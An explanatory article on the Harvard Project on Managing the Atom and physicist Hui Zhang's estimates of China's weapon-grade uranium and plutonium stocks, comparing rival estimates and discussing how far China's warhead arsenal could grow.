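# Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom: China's nuclear forces and US-China nuclear talks

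## The Harvard project, Hui Zhang and the basics of nuclear material

The Project on Managing the Atom is a nuclear policy research group at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. Hui Zhang, a physicist on its staff, estimates how much bomb material China has made and how many warheads that material could supply. The Project also takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, who often refer to Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

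### The Project and its people

The Project began in 1996, according to *Grant Search*, the awards database of the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders. Its mission is to research how to limit the dangers of nuclear technology while making the most of its benefits. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Belfer Center researchers spent years before September 2001 warning that terrorists might obtain fissile material, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon.

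Matthew Bunn has been the Project's faculty lead since 2009. In *Managing the Atom*, Bunn describes a group of roughly a dozen research fellows at a time, with "no single view on nuclear policies", so Zhang's conclusions about China are his own and not a Harvard position. The group is a joint venture of several Belfer programs, as Bunn (2021) told new fellows in *Managing the Atom Orientation*, so some of its leaders hold two posts. Steven Miller, whom the Belfer Center lists as the Project's co-principal investigator, also directs the center's International Security Program and edits the journal *International Security*. He co-chairs the US committee of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists that has brought nuclear experts together privately since the Cold War. Francesca Giovannini, the Project's executive director, previously worked in Vienna for the organization that prepares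 the treaty banning nuclear tests, according to the Belfer Center.

Zhang took his doctorate in nuclear physics in 1996 at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton and in September 1999 came to the Kennedy School, where he leads the Project's research on China's nuclear policies, according to the Belfer Center. He has published much of his technical work in the journal *Science & Global Security* and with the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts to which he belongs. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (MIT Press, 2025), his history of China's warheads, draws on what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called little-known accounts from Chinese nuclear scientists.

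### Why outsiders have to estimate

China does not publish the number of its warheads, the size of its military stocks, or the capacity of its enrichment plants. The available warhead counts come from outside the country. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the total at about 620. China has also never declared that it stopped making fissile material for weapons. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, concludes that it stopped in 1987, but he had to piece that date together.

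Under guidelines that China and eight other states adopted in the late 1990s, governments report their civilian plutonium stocks each year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. China reported 25.4 kilograms for the end of 2015, and its last declaration was for 2016. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Zhang (2026) urges Beijing to resume the reports.

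The gap is more serious because reporting ended just before China's stock of civilian plutonium was set to grow. In 2015 China had one pilot plant for separating civilian plutonium, and technical faults kept it shut most of the time. In July of that year the state nuclear company, CNNC, began preparing the site of a much larger plant. Zhang calculated that this plant would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. That is some eighty times the entire 2015 stock. A missing declaration is not evidence that China has diverted any plutonium to weapons, but outsiders now have to guess at a quantity they could once look up.

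### Two routes to bomb material

The first route starts with natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and either pump it through fine membranes (gaseous diffusion) or spin it in centrifuges. China's two Cold War plants used gaseous diffusion, and its newer plants use centrifuges. One pass barely changes the mixture, so a plant links many stages into a cascade, which produces enriched uranium and a depleted remainder called tails. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to at most about 5 percent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) begins at 20 percent, and Zhang takes 90 percent as weapon-grade.

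Engineers state the effort in separative work units (SWU). If F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, and x is the uranium-235 fraction of each, then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

With tails of 0.3 percent, producing a kilogram of 5 percent reactor fuel takes 7.2 SWU, and producing a kilogram of 90 percent HEU takes about 193. Uranium enriched to 5 percent has already undergone about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a plant built for reactor fuel is also a potential weapons plant.

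HEU output also depends on the tails. If operators leave 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3, the same plant makes about 13 percent more HEU in a year but uses about half again as much natural uranium. China has never published the tails setting of its old plants, so even an exact figure for their SWU would leave some doubt about how much HEU they made.

The second route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then, within days, into plutonium-239. Workers remove the fuel, let it cool and reprocess it by dissolving it in acid and using a solvent to separate the plutonium and uranium from the intensely radioactive waste. China did this at two complexes, Jiuquan in Gansu province and Guangyuan in Sichuan, each with one production reactor. Zhang assumes that the reactors performed like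 a similar Soviet design and made about 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, a 600-megawatt reactor running at full power makes a little over half a kilogram a day.

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the less suitable its plutonium is for weapons. Some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. In a bomb, those neutrons can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully compressed the metal, which reduces the yield. Producers of weapon-grade plutonium therefore irradiate uranium only briefly. Power companies leave fuel in for years to get the most energy from it, so its plutonium is reactor-grade. A weapon designer can still use reactor-grade plutonium, but it gives off more heat and makes a reliable weapon harder to build. Civilian programs blend reactor-grade plutonium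 with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel.

Breeder reactors, which can make more fissile material than they consume, blur this division. A "blanket" of almost pure uranium-238 surrounds the core. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, points out that if operators remove the blanket while it is only lightly irradiated, the plutonium in it is weapon-grade, even though the reactor is producing electricity.

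### From stocks to warheads, and to policy

A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages. The primary is a small fission bomb, usually of plutonium, and its explosion sets off the secondary, which in Zhang's accounting contains HEU. A state therefore needs both materials, and the one that runs out first limits the arsenal:

maximum warheads = the smaller of (plutonium stock ÷ plutonium per warhead) and (HEU stock ÷ HEU per warhead).

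By Zhang's latest figures, China's old plutonium would be enough for about 830 warheads and its old HEU for about 700, so HEU sets the limit. Both materials last far longer than any warhead, and a state can recover them from weapons it retires. Tritium, a gas that boosts the primary, decays by 5.5 percent a year and needs steady replacement. The warhead limit depends on the assumed design and would be higher if each warhead needed less material. It is also a theoretical maximum, since some material is always in process or in reserve and a government may want fewer weapons than it could build.

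For more than thirty years, China seemed to want only a small nuclear arsenal. Its stockpile stayed in the low 200s, which fitted a policy of minimum deterrence, meaning that a country keeps only as many nuclear weapons as are thought necessary to deter an attack. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has also promised no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. The two policies support each other because a country that plans only to retaliate can make do with a small force if enough of it would survive a first strike.

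China has also long supported a fissile material cutoff treaty, a proposed ban on new production of fissile material for weapons that governments have discussed since the 1990s but never concluded. Zhang argues that renewed production would contradict that support, and he asks whether China is abandoning minimum deterrence. An estimate of China's uranium stock can therefore help readers judge its intentions as well as its capabilities, although a government might also want a larger stock only because it feared its deterrent might not survive.

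### What the estimates rest on

Zhang works from satellite imagery, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese experts. The main publication is *China Today: Nuclear Industry*, an official history of the industry published in Beijing in 1987. It gives many dates and percentages but few absolute quantities, and it is sometimes vague about important details. For example, it reports that work began in September 1984 to make a plutonium reactor generate electricity as well, but it doesn't specify which of the two reactors. Zhang settled on the one at Guangyuan after comparing the passage with a 1990 Chinese paper.

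Zhang fills many of the gaps with memoirs and blogs by nuclear workers. For Guangyuan he uses the account of Zheng Jingdong, a senior engineer there, whom he considers reliable because Zheng had read the first volume of the plant's own history and helped edit the second. Other testimony is thinner. The evidence that the Jiuquan reactor had closed by November 1986 is a blog by a former worker who visited on the 8th of that month and found it shut. Workers' memories also sometimes conflict with Zhang's reconstruction. Zheng says the last phase of the Guangyuan reactor lasted until 1986, but Zhang estimates that it made plutonium only until 1984. Zhang also has to turn slogans from newspapers and company histories into numbers. The Lanzhou enrichment plant claimed that "one plant becomes two plants", which the company dated to 1984 and a provincial reporter to 1978. Zhang suspects the reporter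 rounded up to two from 1.5 or 1.7.

Technical papers are more exact, and the useful number is often in a paper on another subject. Zhang took the final capacity of the Lanzhou diffusion plant from a conference paper on radiation protection during the plant's clean-up. The 1990 paper gave the design power of each plutonium reactor as 600 megawatts, while outside analysts had assumed about 250. But a design figure describes what engineers intended, and the Jiuquan reactor, which started up in 1966, did not reach its design power until mid-1975, after a meltdown in one fuel channel and a leak in the tank beneath its core.

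For newer plants, Zhang also reads procurement notices. The Belfer Center reported in 2021 that he had used bidding and purchase documents to infer that China was building a second large reprocessing plant. Such documents can reveal a project long before any official mentions it, but they are a poor guide to timing because projects stall. For example, CNNC began work on a third large centrifuge plant at Emeishan, in Sichuan, in early 2015 and then stopped for more than five years.

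Satellite images show that pause. In *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan*, Zhang (2026) compares images over time to show that the site was still idle in June 2020, that construction resumed late that year and that it finished around November 2021. Operations are harder to track than construction, because a roof hides how far the centrifuges are enriching and signs of heat can be ambiguous. China has not announced the start of its second large breeder reactor, though thermal images from October 2026 fit a running reactor. In *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, Zhang (2026) cautions that the two units on the site share one outlet for cooling water, so warm water alone cannot show which of them is on.

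The cooling towers at Jiuquan show how imprecise such inferences can be. Zhang used their width in satellite pictures to estimate that each of the six could shed between 14 and 140 megawatts of heat, or 84 to 840 in total. Both the old figure of 250 and the new one of 600 fall within that range. Governments with far better equipment have also misread buildings. American intelligence watched the Lanzhou plant from about 1959 and judged its main hall too small to make weapon-grade uranium, until debris from the 1964 test proved that the bomb used uranium.

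Zhang's conversations with Chinese experts are the hardest of his sources for others to check, because he seldom names the people he spoke to. He assumes that the Heping enrichment plant in Sichuan stopped making HEU for weapons in 1987 partly because Chinese experts supported that date in numerous discussions. If they were wrong, the true HEU stock could be well above his estimated range.

The Project's meetings with Chinese specialists, including a round in July 2025, are close to what diplomats call Track II dialogue, in which academics, former officials and other private individuals talk outside government channels. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so they are freer to discuss subjects that officials avoid.

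## How Zhang estimates China's weapons uranium and plutonium

In a January 2018 IPFM report, Zhang estimates China's stock of weapon-grade HEU at 14±3 tons and its plutonium for weapons at 2.9±0.6 tons. He calculates how much each plant could have made each year, adds up the years, and subtracts what China used or lost. He lists his assumptions, so readers can redo the calculation with different ones.

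### Uranium

A diffusion plant's output depends on its capacity, measured in SWU, a unit of enrichment effort. Zhang infers that the Lanzhou plant was designed for 100,000 SWU a year, because its final capacity of 250,000 was 2.5 times the original design. According to *China Today*, the official history, the plant reached its design capacity by mid-1975. No Chinese figure exists for the first years, so Zhang uses 25,000 SWU a year, close to what the American physicist Ralph Lapp guessed in 1971 from the record of the US plant at Oak Ridge. Zhang assumes that capacity rose steadily between these points and then to 170,000 SWU a year in 1979, after which he thinks Lanzhou stopped making HEU. The total is 1.2 million SWU, enough for about 6.4 tons of HEU.

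The Heping plant made nearly two-thirds of the HEU, and Zhang knows less about it. A trade union bulletin from 2010 reported that the enterprise running Heping had raised its total capacity to eight times what Heping could do before 2001. Zhang takes this total to include two centrifuge plants near Emeishan, of 250,000 and 800,000 SWU, and a 45 percent increase at Heping itself. If x is Heping's old capacity, then

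1.45x + 250,000 + 800,000 = 8x, so x ≈ 160,000 SWU a year.

According to another account, Heping had reached 1.5 times its design capacity by 1980, which implies a design capacity of about 110,000 SWU a year. This method is clever but fragile, because a 10 percent error in the size of the centrifuge plants becomes a 10 percent error in x. The bulletin also came out about three years before the larger centrifuge plant started up, so if Zhang reads it correctly, the eightfold figure included capacity that wasn't yet running. From June 1970 through 1987, Heping would have produced about 2.2 million SWU, enough for 11.2 tons of HEU.

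Zhang then subtracts everything that did not end up in the weapons stock:

| Item | Million SWU | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work done by both plants | 3.38 | Capacity histories |
| Recycled feed | −0.2 | Uranium from used reactor fuel has less uranium-235 than natural uranium and needs more work |
| Submarine fuel | −0.2 | Ten cores, each with 2.8 tons of 5 percent uranium |
| Research reactor fuel | −0.1 | About 335 kg of HEU |
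| Nuclear tests | −0.15 | About 750 kg of HEU over 45 tests |
| Process losses | −0.02 | 0.5 percent, the US rate |
| Possible transfer to Pakistan | −0.01 | 50 kg, claimed by A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's HEU program; many Chinese experts doubt it |
| Left for weapons | 2.7 | |

At 193 SWU per kilogram, 2.7 million SWU comes to 14 tons. Some of the entries are rough. The research fuel needed only about 64,000 SWU, which Zhang rounds up to 0.1 million. For recycled feed, he calculates an extra 0.3 million SWU if China reused all of its reactor uranium. He assumes it reused half and rounds the resulting 0.15 million up to 0.2 million. Rounding these two entries lowers the estimated stock by nearly half a ton.

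Zhang attributes most of the ±3-ton uncertainty to the tails, the share of uranium-235 left in the waste stream, which he assumes was 0.3 percent for nearly the whole period. Higher tails would mean more HEU from the same enrichment work, and tails of 0.2 percent would mean about 15 percent less. China recycled reactor uranium because it was short of good ore, and the shortage also gave it a reason to keep the tails low. That would favor the lower half of Zhang's range.

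The date when Lanzhou switched to reactor fuel could matter even more. In October 1979 the ministry in charge asked to export enriched uranium, Deng Xiaoping approved at once, and sales began in 1981. Zhang infers that Lanzhou stopped making HEU in 1980, whereas earlier analysts had generally assumed 1987. If the plant had made only HEU for those eight years, it would have added about 8 tons, far more than the ±3-ton margin of error. The exports make that very unlikely, but Lanzhou could have made some HEU alongside the export fuel.

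The main unknowns for China, plant capacity and working life, also affect estimates of France's HEU stock. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues estimate the French stock at 25±6 tons, but they note a 2014 analysis that suggests between 6±2 and 10±2 tons. The lower figures are based on a smaller capacity and a shorter working life for the French plant.

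### Plutonium

For plutonium, Zhang starts from the heat of the reactor. China's two production reactors each had a design power of 600 megawatts. If one of them ran 80 percent of the time, or 292 days a year, and made 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would produce

600 × 292 × 0.9 = 157,680 grams, or about 158 kilograms a year.

The figure of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day comes from Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7, where a ton of uranium produced 468 megawatt-days of heat and contained 420 grams of plutonium when it was removed.

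Neither Chinese reactor stayed at 158 kilograms for long. Jiuquan took more than eight years to reach its design power. Guangyuan took ten months, because its operators had learned from Jiuquan. In the late 1970s Beijing demanded more from both, and the operators raised the power and left the fuel in longer. At Jiuquan they also ran the reactor for 324 days a year instead of 288. Multiplying out Zhang's assumptions for each period gives roughly these amounts:

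| Reactor and period | Assumption | Plutonium (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jiuquan, 1967–1973 | Power climbs from 0.5 to 85 percent of design | 430 |
| Jiuquan, 1974 to mid-1975 | 103 days of repairs, then a climb to full power | 180 |
| Jiuquan, mid-1975 to 1979 | Output rises to 1.2 times the design rate | 780 |
| Jiuquan, 1980 to November 1986 | Half the 1979 rate | 650 |
| Guangyuan, December 1973 to October 1974 | Start-up | 30 |
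| Guangyuan, November 1974 to 1976 | Design rate | 340 |
| Guangyuan, 1977–1979 | Output rises to 1.3 times the design rate | 570 |
| Guangyuan, 1980 to August 1984 | Half the 1979 rate | 480 |

Jiuquan therefore made about 2.0 tons of plutonium and Guangyuan about 1.4. Zhang subtracts 120 to 240 kilograms because China also used the reactors to make tritium for its warheads. Making a kilogram of tritium reduces plutonium output by about 72 kilograms, and he thinks China needed between 1.7 and 3.3 kilograms of tritium by 1987. That leaves about 3.2 tons. He then subtracts 160 kilograms for losses in processing and 200 for nuclear tests, at about 5 kilograms in each of 38 tests. Zhang gets 2.9 tons rather than 2.84 because the total before rounding is slightly higher than 3.2.

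The allowance for losses is probably too small. Zhang uses 5 percent for reprocessing and fabrication together and calls this conservatively low. The United States and Russia each lost about 5 percent in fabrication alone, and Soviet reprocessing plants lost another 3 to 5 percent in the mid-1960s. If China lost 10 percent in all, the stock would be about 160 kilograms smaller.

A much bigger uncertainty is how far output fell after 1980. About a third of all the plutonium in Zhang's model comes from those years, and he found no production figures for them. The central government had cut its requirements, and an account written for the Jiuquan plant's fiftieth anniversary described a rapid fall in output. Zhang also reasoned that China had roughly halved its HEU production when Lanzhou switched to reactor fuel, so he assumed that plutonium production had halved too. If the true cut was 25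 percent, China made 560 kilograms more than he estimates, and if it was 75 percent, 560 kilograms less. This range accounts for most of the ±0.6 tons of uncertainty in his estimate.

### Why the 2011 figures changed

In *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (2011), Zhang had estimated 16±4 tons of HEU and 1.8±0.5 tons of plutonium. He later lowered the HEU figure, mainly because he had overestimated production at the Heping plant. His 2011 estimate for Heping relied mostly on satellite images, which showed a building slightly larger than Lanzhou's, and a report that the plant could do 200,000 to 250,000 SWU a year. He assumed that it opened around 1975 and reached 230,000 SWU a year by 1979. It had opened in 1970, but he later estimated that it did not reach 230,000 until 2004. This correction removed about half a million SWU from his total, and the new deduction for recycled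 feed removed another 0.2 million. The Institute for Science and International Security had estimated 19.4±5 tons of HEU, and Zhang says that it also assumed the Heping plant was much larger than it was.

The plutonium figure rose because Zhang had found a better number for the reactors' power. In 2011 he used 250 megawatts, but the 1990 Chinese paper gave 600. Several facts support the higher figure. The paper's first author directed an expert panel for the State Council's nuclear power office. Chinese accounts from the plants called Jiuquan a "1.2 reactor" and Guangyuan a "1.3 reactor" after their upgrades, and the pair "2.5 reactors", a sum that makes sense only if both had the same design power. China also began but never finished a third reactor of the same kind, in caves at Fuling. It has 2,001 fuel channels, the same number as each of two Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7, one of which was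 designed for 400 megawatts and later ran at 1,200.

Raising the power from 250 to 600 megawatts would have multiplied the estimate by 2.4 on its own, but estimated production rose only from 2 tons to 3.4 before the tritium deduction, partly because Zhang also changed his assumptions about the 1980s. In 2011 he had assumed that Jiuquan ran at its peak rate until it closed, which he dated to 1984, and that Guangyuan might have run until 1989. The assumption that output halved after 1980 is therefore newer and weaker than the reactor power figure, and it lowers the estimate.

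The revision also shows that Zhang's error ranges cover only the doubts he knew about. In 2011 he put total plutonium production at 1.5 to 2.5 tons, and in the later report at 2.6 to 3.8 tons, so the two ranges do not overlap. He did not know in 2011 that his figure for the reactor power was wrong by more than a factor of two. In *A History of China's Plutonium Production*, Wright and Gronlund (2003) had given a much wider range of 2 to 5 tons, which includes all of Zhang's later range. Wright (2011) explained in *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* that the 5-ton upper end allowed for a considerably larger reactor at Guangyuan.

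### Did production end in 1987?

The evidence is much better for plutonium than for uranium. According to the Jiuquan anniversary account, a State Council meeting chaired by Vice Premier Li Peng decided in August 1987 to "close the reactor and stop reprocessing". The child of a worker at the Guangyuan plant wrote that leaders meeting at Beidaihe that month ordered the plant to end military production. The plant's own history fits this, since its first volume covers 1969 to 1987 and its second begins in 1988.

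By then Beijing had been cutting back for years. In 1982 it told the nuclear industry to improve the quality of its products rather than pursue quantity. That June it suspended work on the plutonium complex at Fuling, where more than 60,000 soldiers and scientists had worked. About 85 percent of the civil engineering was finished, and Beijing probably would not have stopped so late if it had wanted much more plutonium.

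The exact closing dates are less certain. Zhang's model stops plutonium production at Guangyuan in August 1984, although elsewhere in the report he agrees with the engineer Zheng Jingdong that the reactor probably closed in 1986. If the reactor kept making plutonium at half rate until the end of 1986, it would have added about 240 kilograms, which is within the margin of error.

Zhang cites no order to stop producing uranium for weapons. He bases his date for the end of weapons production at Heping on accounts from Chinese experts, the plutonium decisions and Lanzhou's earlier switch. Heping kept running after that date. At its 1987 capacity, it could have made about 0.8 tons of HEU a year, so four more years of weapons production would have pushed the stock above the top of his range. China demolished the Lanzhou plant in 2017, which leaves less physical evidence for checking its part of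 the record.

Friess and colleagues still use different dates from Zhang's in the tables they prepare for IPFM. They list Chinese HEU production as ending in 1987–89 and plutonium production as ending in 1991, but they also give Zhang's stock figures. The 1991 date is inconsistent with Zhang's plutonium figure, because Zhang gets 2.9 tons only by assuming that both reactors had stopped by November 1986.

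### Rival estimates

The highest plutonium estimate comes from two memos written for the Potomac Foundation in 2013 by Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, and Tatiana Anichkina. Their work is best known through *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (2021), a reassessment by Swegle and Yeaw, two American weapons analysts working with a University of Nebraska institute. Esin and Anichkina estimated that Jiuquan produced 1.8 tons, close to Zhang's figure, and that Guangyuan produced up to 4.5 tons by 1990 and possibly 2.9 tons more by 2009. That makes 6.3 to 9.2 tons for the two sites. They relied on three unnamed scientists from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, who told them that the Guangyuan reactor ran at 850 megawatts and could make 280 kilograms of plutonium a year.

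Swegle and Yeaw found these numbers implausible. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, an 850-megawatt reactor makes 280 kilograms a year only if it runs at full power for all 365 days, with no stops for maintenance or refueling. To reach 4.5 tons by 1990, it would have had to do that for sixteen years in a row. Making the extra 2.9 tons from 1990 to 2009 would have required about 153 kilograms a year, or 200 days at full power every year. (Swegle and Yeaw give 125 kilograms and 163 days, so the correct figures strengthen their objection.) According to Chinese accounts, military work at the plant had ended by 1988, and Zhang reports that decommissioning began after 1990.

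The Russian scientists' claim to inside knowledge is also doubtful. They said they had taken part in Soviet assistance to China's nuclear complex. But Moscow withdrew its experts in August 1960, and China did not start looking for a site at Guangyuan until October 1968. It built the reactor there partly because it feared a Soviet attack. It's hard to see how Soviet advisers would have learned the reactor's operating power.

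Swegle and Yeaw's own estimate deserves more attention because it keeps most of Zhang's model, including the 600 megawatts. They calculate that his assumptions give 3,450 kilograms before any deductions. They then assume that both reactors stayed at their 1979 peak, instead of halving their output as Zhang does, and that Guangyuan ran until the end of 1987. With these changes, each reactor produces a little over 2,600 kilograms, for a total of 5,200. Roughly 1,100 kilograms of the increase comes from dropping the halving and 700 from the later closing date.

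Swegle and Yeaw call the halving undocumented, which is only partly fair. Zhang has a source for a rapid fall at Jiuquan and an official history that describes lower government requirements. But he has no evidence for the size of the cut, and for Guangyuan he relies on analogy. Assuming no cut goes against the Chinese accounts. The closing date of 1987 is also weak, as they acknowledge, because the reprocessing plant could have kept treating old fuel after the reactor stopped. The 5,200-kilogram figure should be used as an upper limit, which is how they describe it.

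Swegle and Yeaw's 5.2 tons is also a production estimate, so it is comparable to Zhang's 3.4 tons produced, not his stock of 2.9 tons. They assume that reprocessing recovered virtually all the plutonium, and they subtract nothing for tritium or tests. Zhang's deductions would reduce their figure to about 4.6 tons available for weapons.

Even so, they have found a real weakness in Zhang's estimate. If output fell by 25 percent after 1980, which Zhang allows, and Guangyuan made plutonium until the end of 1986, China would have about 3.8 tons left after the usual deductions, above the top of Zhang's range. It is harder to see how Zhang could have overestimated the stock, since the estimate already assumes that Guangyuan stopped at the earliest plausible date. The true stock is therefore more likely to be above 2.9 tons than below it, though probably well short of 4.6.

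Zhang does not appear to have published a reply. The higher estimate still circulates in Washington. Yeaw is now the US assistant secretary of state for arms control. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) cites the 2021 paper as estimating that China has enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 weapons. Swegle and Yeaw calculated the 860 from Zhang's production figure and the 1,300 from their own upper limit.

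IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that China has about 3 tons of plutonium in weapons or available for them, compared with 38.4 tons for the United States and about 88 for Russia. The Chinese figure appears to still be Zhang's 2.9 tons, rounded, and he is a member of IPFM, so it adds no independent support to his estimate.

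## New plants, smaller warheads and how far the arsenal could grow

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, up from about 290 in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). The current figure matches the Nuclear Notebook, a column that Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists write for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and noted that production had slowed, but still forecast more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable Pentagon report* (2025). China would have to add nearly 100 warheads a year to reach that total.

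The two counts support each other less than they seem to. China has built about 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts since 2020, and Kristensen's team can reach the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to them. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of the silos hold missiles. Kristensen's team found no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though China could have loaded missiles between images. The team's total of 620 therefore includes many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding.

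The forecast is less reliable than the count. The Bulletin team suspects that the Pentagon simply assumed the growth rate from 2019 to 2023 would continue. At that rate, China would have about 1,500 warheads in 2035, a figure that the Pentagon published in 2022 but has left out of its reports since 2023. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200.

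### What the old stock allows

A thousand warheads also need enough plutonium and HEU. Zhang's range for the plutonium runs from 2.3 to 3.5 tons, and how much goes into each warhead is secret. Dividing the stock by several plausible amounts gives these ceilings:

| Plutonium per warhead | Stock of 2.3 tons | Stock of 2.9 tons | Stock of 3.5 tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 kg | 460 | 580 | 700 |
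| 4 kg | 575 | 725 | 875 |
| 3.5 kg | 657 | 829 | 1,000 |
| 3 kg | 767 | 967 | 1,167 |

A stock of 2.9 tons could support from about 600 to almost 1,000 warheads, depending on how much plutonium each one uses. Zhang's figure of about 830 implies 3.5 kilograms per warhead. The Bulletin team thinks the same stock might support about 1,000, which implies 2.9 kilograms. Analysts who disagree about whether China needs new plutonium to reach 1,000 warheads may therefore differ only on the amount per warhead, not on the size of the stock.

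Zhang's lower ceiling for HEU, about 700 warheads, works out at 20 kilograms each, so reaching 1,000 would take another 6 tons. Producing that would require about 1.2 million SWU, roughly six weeks' work for China's present enrichment plants, although CNNC built them to make reactor fuel. In December 2026 Zhang called fissile material "a weaker constraint than often assumed", and this calculation supports that view if China is willing to make more.

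### Smaller warheads

Zhang's 2025 book is about a different constraint, the weight a missile can lift. Lighter warheads allow a missile to carry more of them. In the late 1970s China began a campaign to build a second generation of small, reliable warheads. Zhang worked out what each nuclear test contributed and concludes that the campaign had succeeded by the time China stopped testing in 1996. In *September 2026 Books of Note*, a short review in Arms Control Today, Liang (2026) highlights the most important consequence, which is that China's modern missiles may be able to deliver at least twice as many warheads as open-source estimates usually assume.

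Filling all 320 new silos with single-warhead missiles would take 320 warheads. With three warheads per missile, it would take 960, more than either of Zhang's ceilings. Lighter warheads would also let China retaliate more heavily with the few missiles that survived a first strike, and improve its chances of getting past missile defenses. The book establishes what China could put on its missiles but contains much less information about what it has deployed.

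The Bulletin team already cites the book when it discusses which of China's tested warheads the newest missiles might carry. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, argues that the book shows that Kristensen's organization, and perhaps US intelligence, have badly understated China's capability. He also repeats analyst Rick Fisher's forecast that China could have between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads by 2035.

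Schneider concedes that Fisher's forecast depends on having enough fissile material, but he doesn't calculate how much. At 3 kilograms per warhead, even the low end of the forecast would require 19 tons of plutonium. The Bulletin team cites some estimates that China's two new breeder reactors could together make about 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Nine years at that rate would add 3 tons to the older stock of 2.9 tons, for a total of about 5.9 tons. Fisher's forecast therefore requires a very large source of plutonium that nobody has identified.

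Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, is more interested in what the book reveals about Chinese decisions. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) calls the book "an accomplished study" and thinks Beijing may dislike how much it discloses. But one finding could help Beijing. Zhang calculates that China set off its largest atmospheric tests at 2,000 meters or higher, where they would have produced much less fallout than explosions at ground level. An earlier Japanese estimate of at least 190,000 deaths from fallout is therefore probably much too high.

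Zhao and Zhang disagree about why the arsenal stayed small for so long. In Zhang's account, China based the size of its force on its main adversary. It stopped producing fissile material once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It began to build again after 2011, when its leaders saw the United States as the main threat and worried that American weapons and missile defenses could defeat a small force. Zhao thinks China was mainly too poor to compete, and that its military had wanted a more capable force since the 1980s. China now has the money, and Xi Jinping believes that a stronger arsenal will steady relations with Washington.

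The book contains evidence for both views. China developed a neutron bomb in 1988 and decided not to deploy it, which looks like deliberate restraint. Zhao takes the same episode as a sign that this restraint depended heavily on Deng Xiaoping, so a successor could easily abandon it. American limits on missile defense could slow the buildup if Zhang is right, but would probably do less if Zhao is.

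Zhang and Zhao also differ on whether China could match the United States, which has about 3,700 warheads. Zhang considers parity impossible, while Zhao says China no longer lacks the material means. At 3.5 kilograms each, 3,700 warheads would take about 13 tons of plutonium, more than four times Zhang's estimate of China's stock. Zhao is probably right about China's wealth and industry, but parity would require many years of new plutonium production.

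### The alleged test of 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless".

The public evidence is thin. The test ban treaty organization confirmed that its sensors detected two small seismic events near Lop Nur, China's test site, on that date, but it could not confidently determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, said the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who co-wrote the high estimate of China's plutonium, put the yield at about 10 tons, assuming an explosion in close contact with hard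 rock.

A test in a large underground cavity would send out a much weaker signal, so Schneider argues that the real yield could have been over 400 tons. That's possible, but an earthquake could have produced the same faint signal, and the seismic record can't show which it was. Washington may have other intelligence, but it has not published any.

Zhang's book came out three months before the accusation and covers testing only up to 1996, so it cannot show what happened in 2020. But it does bear on the motive, because Zhang predicts that China has little to gain from new tests when its last designs were already good enough for its modern missiles. Schneider replies that tests of a few hundred tons would still help China develop new types of warhead, and he credits covert tests for much of its progress since 1996. His two arguments are in tension, because the more China had achieved by 1996,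 the less anyone needs secret tests to explain the warheads it has today.

### Steam and plutonium at Jinta

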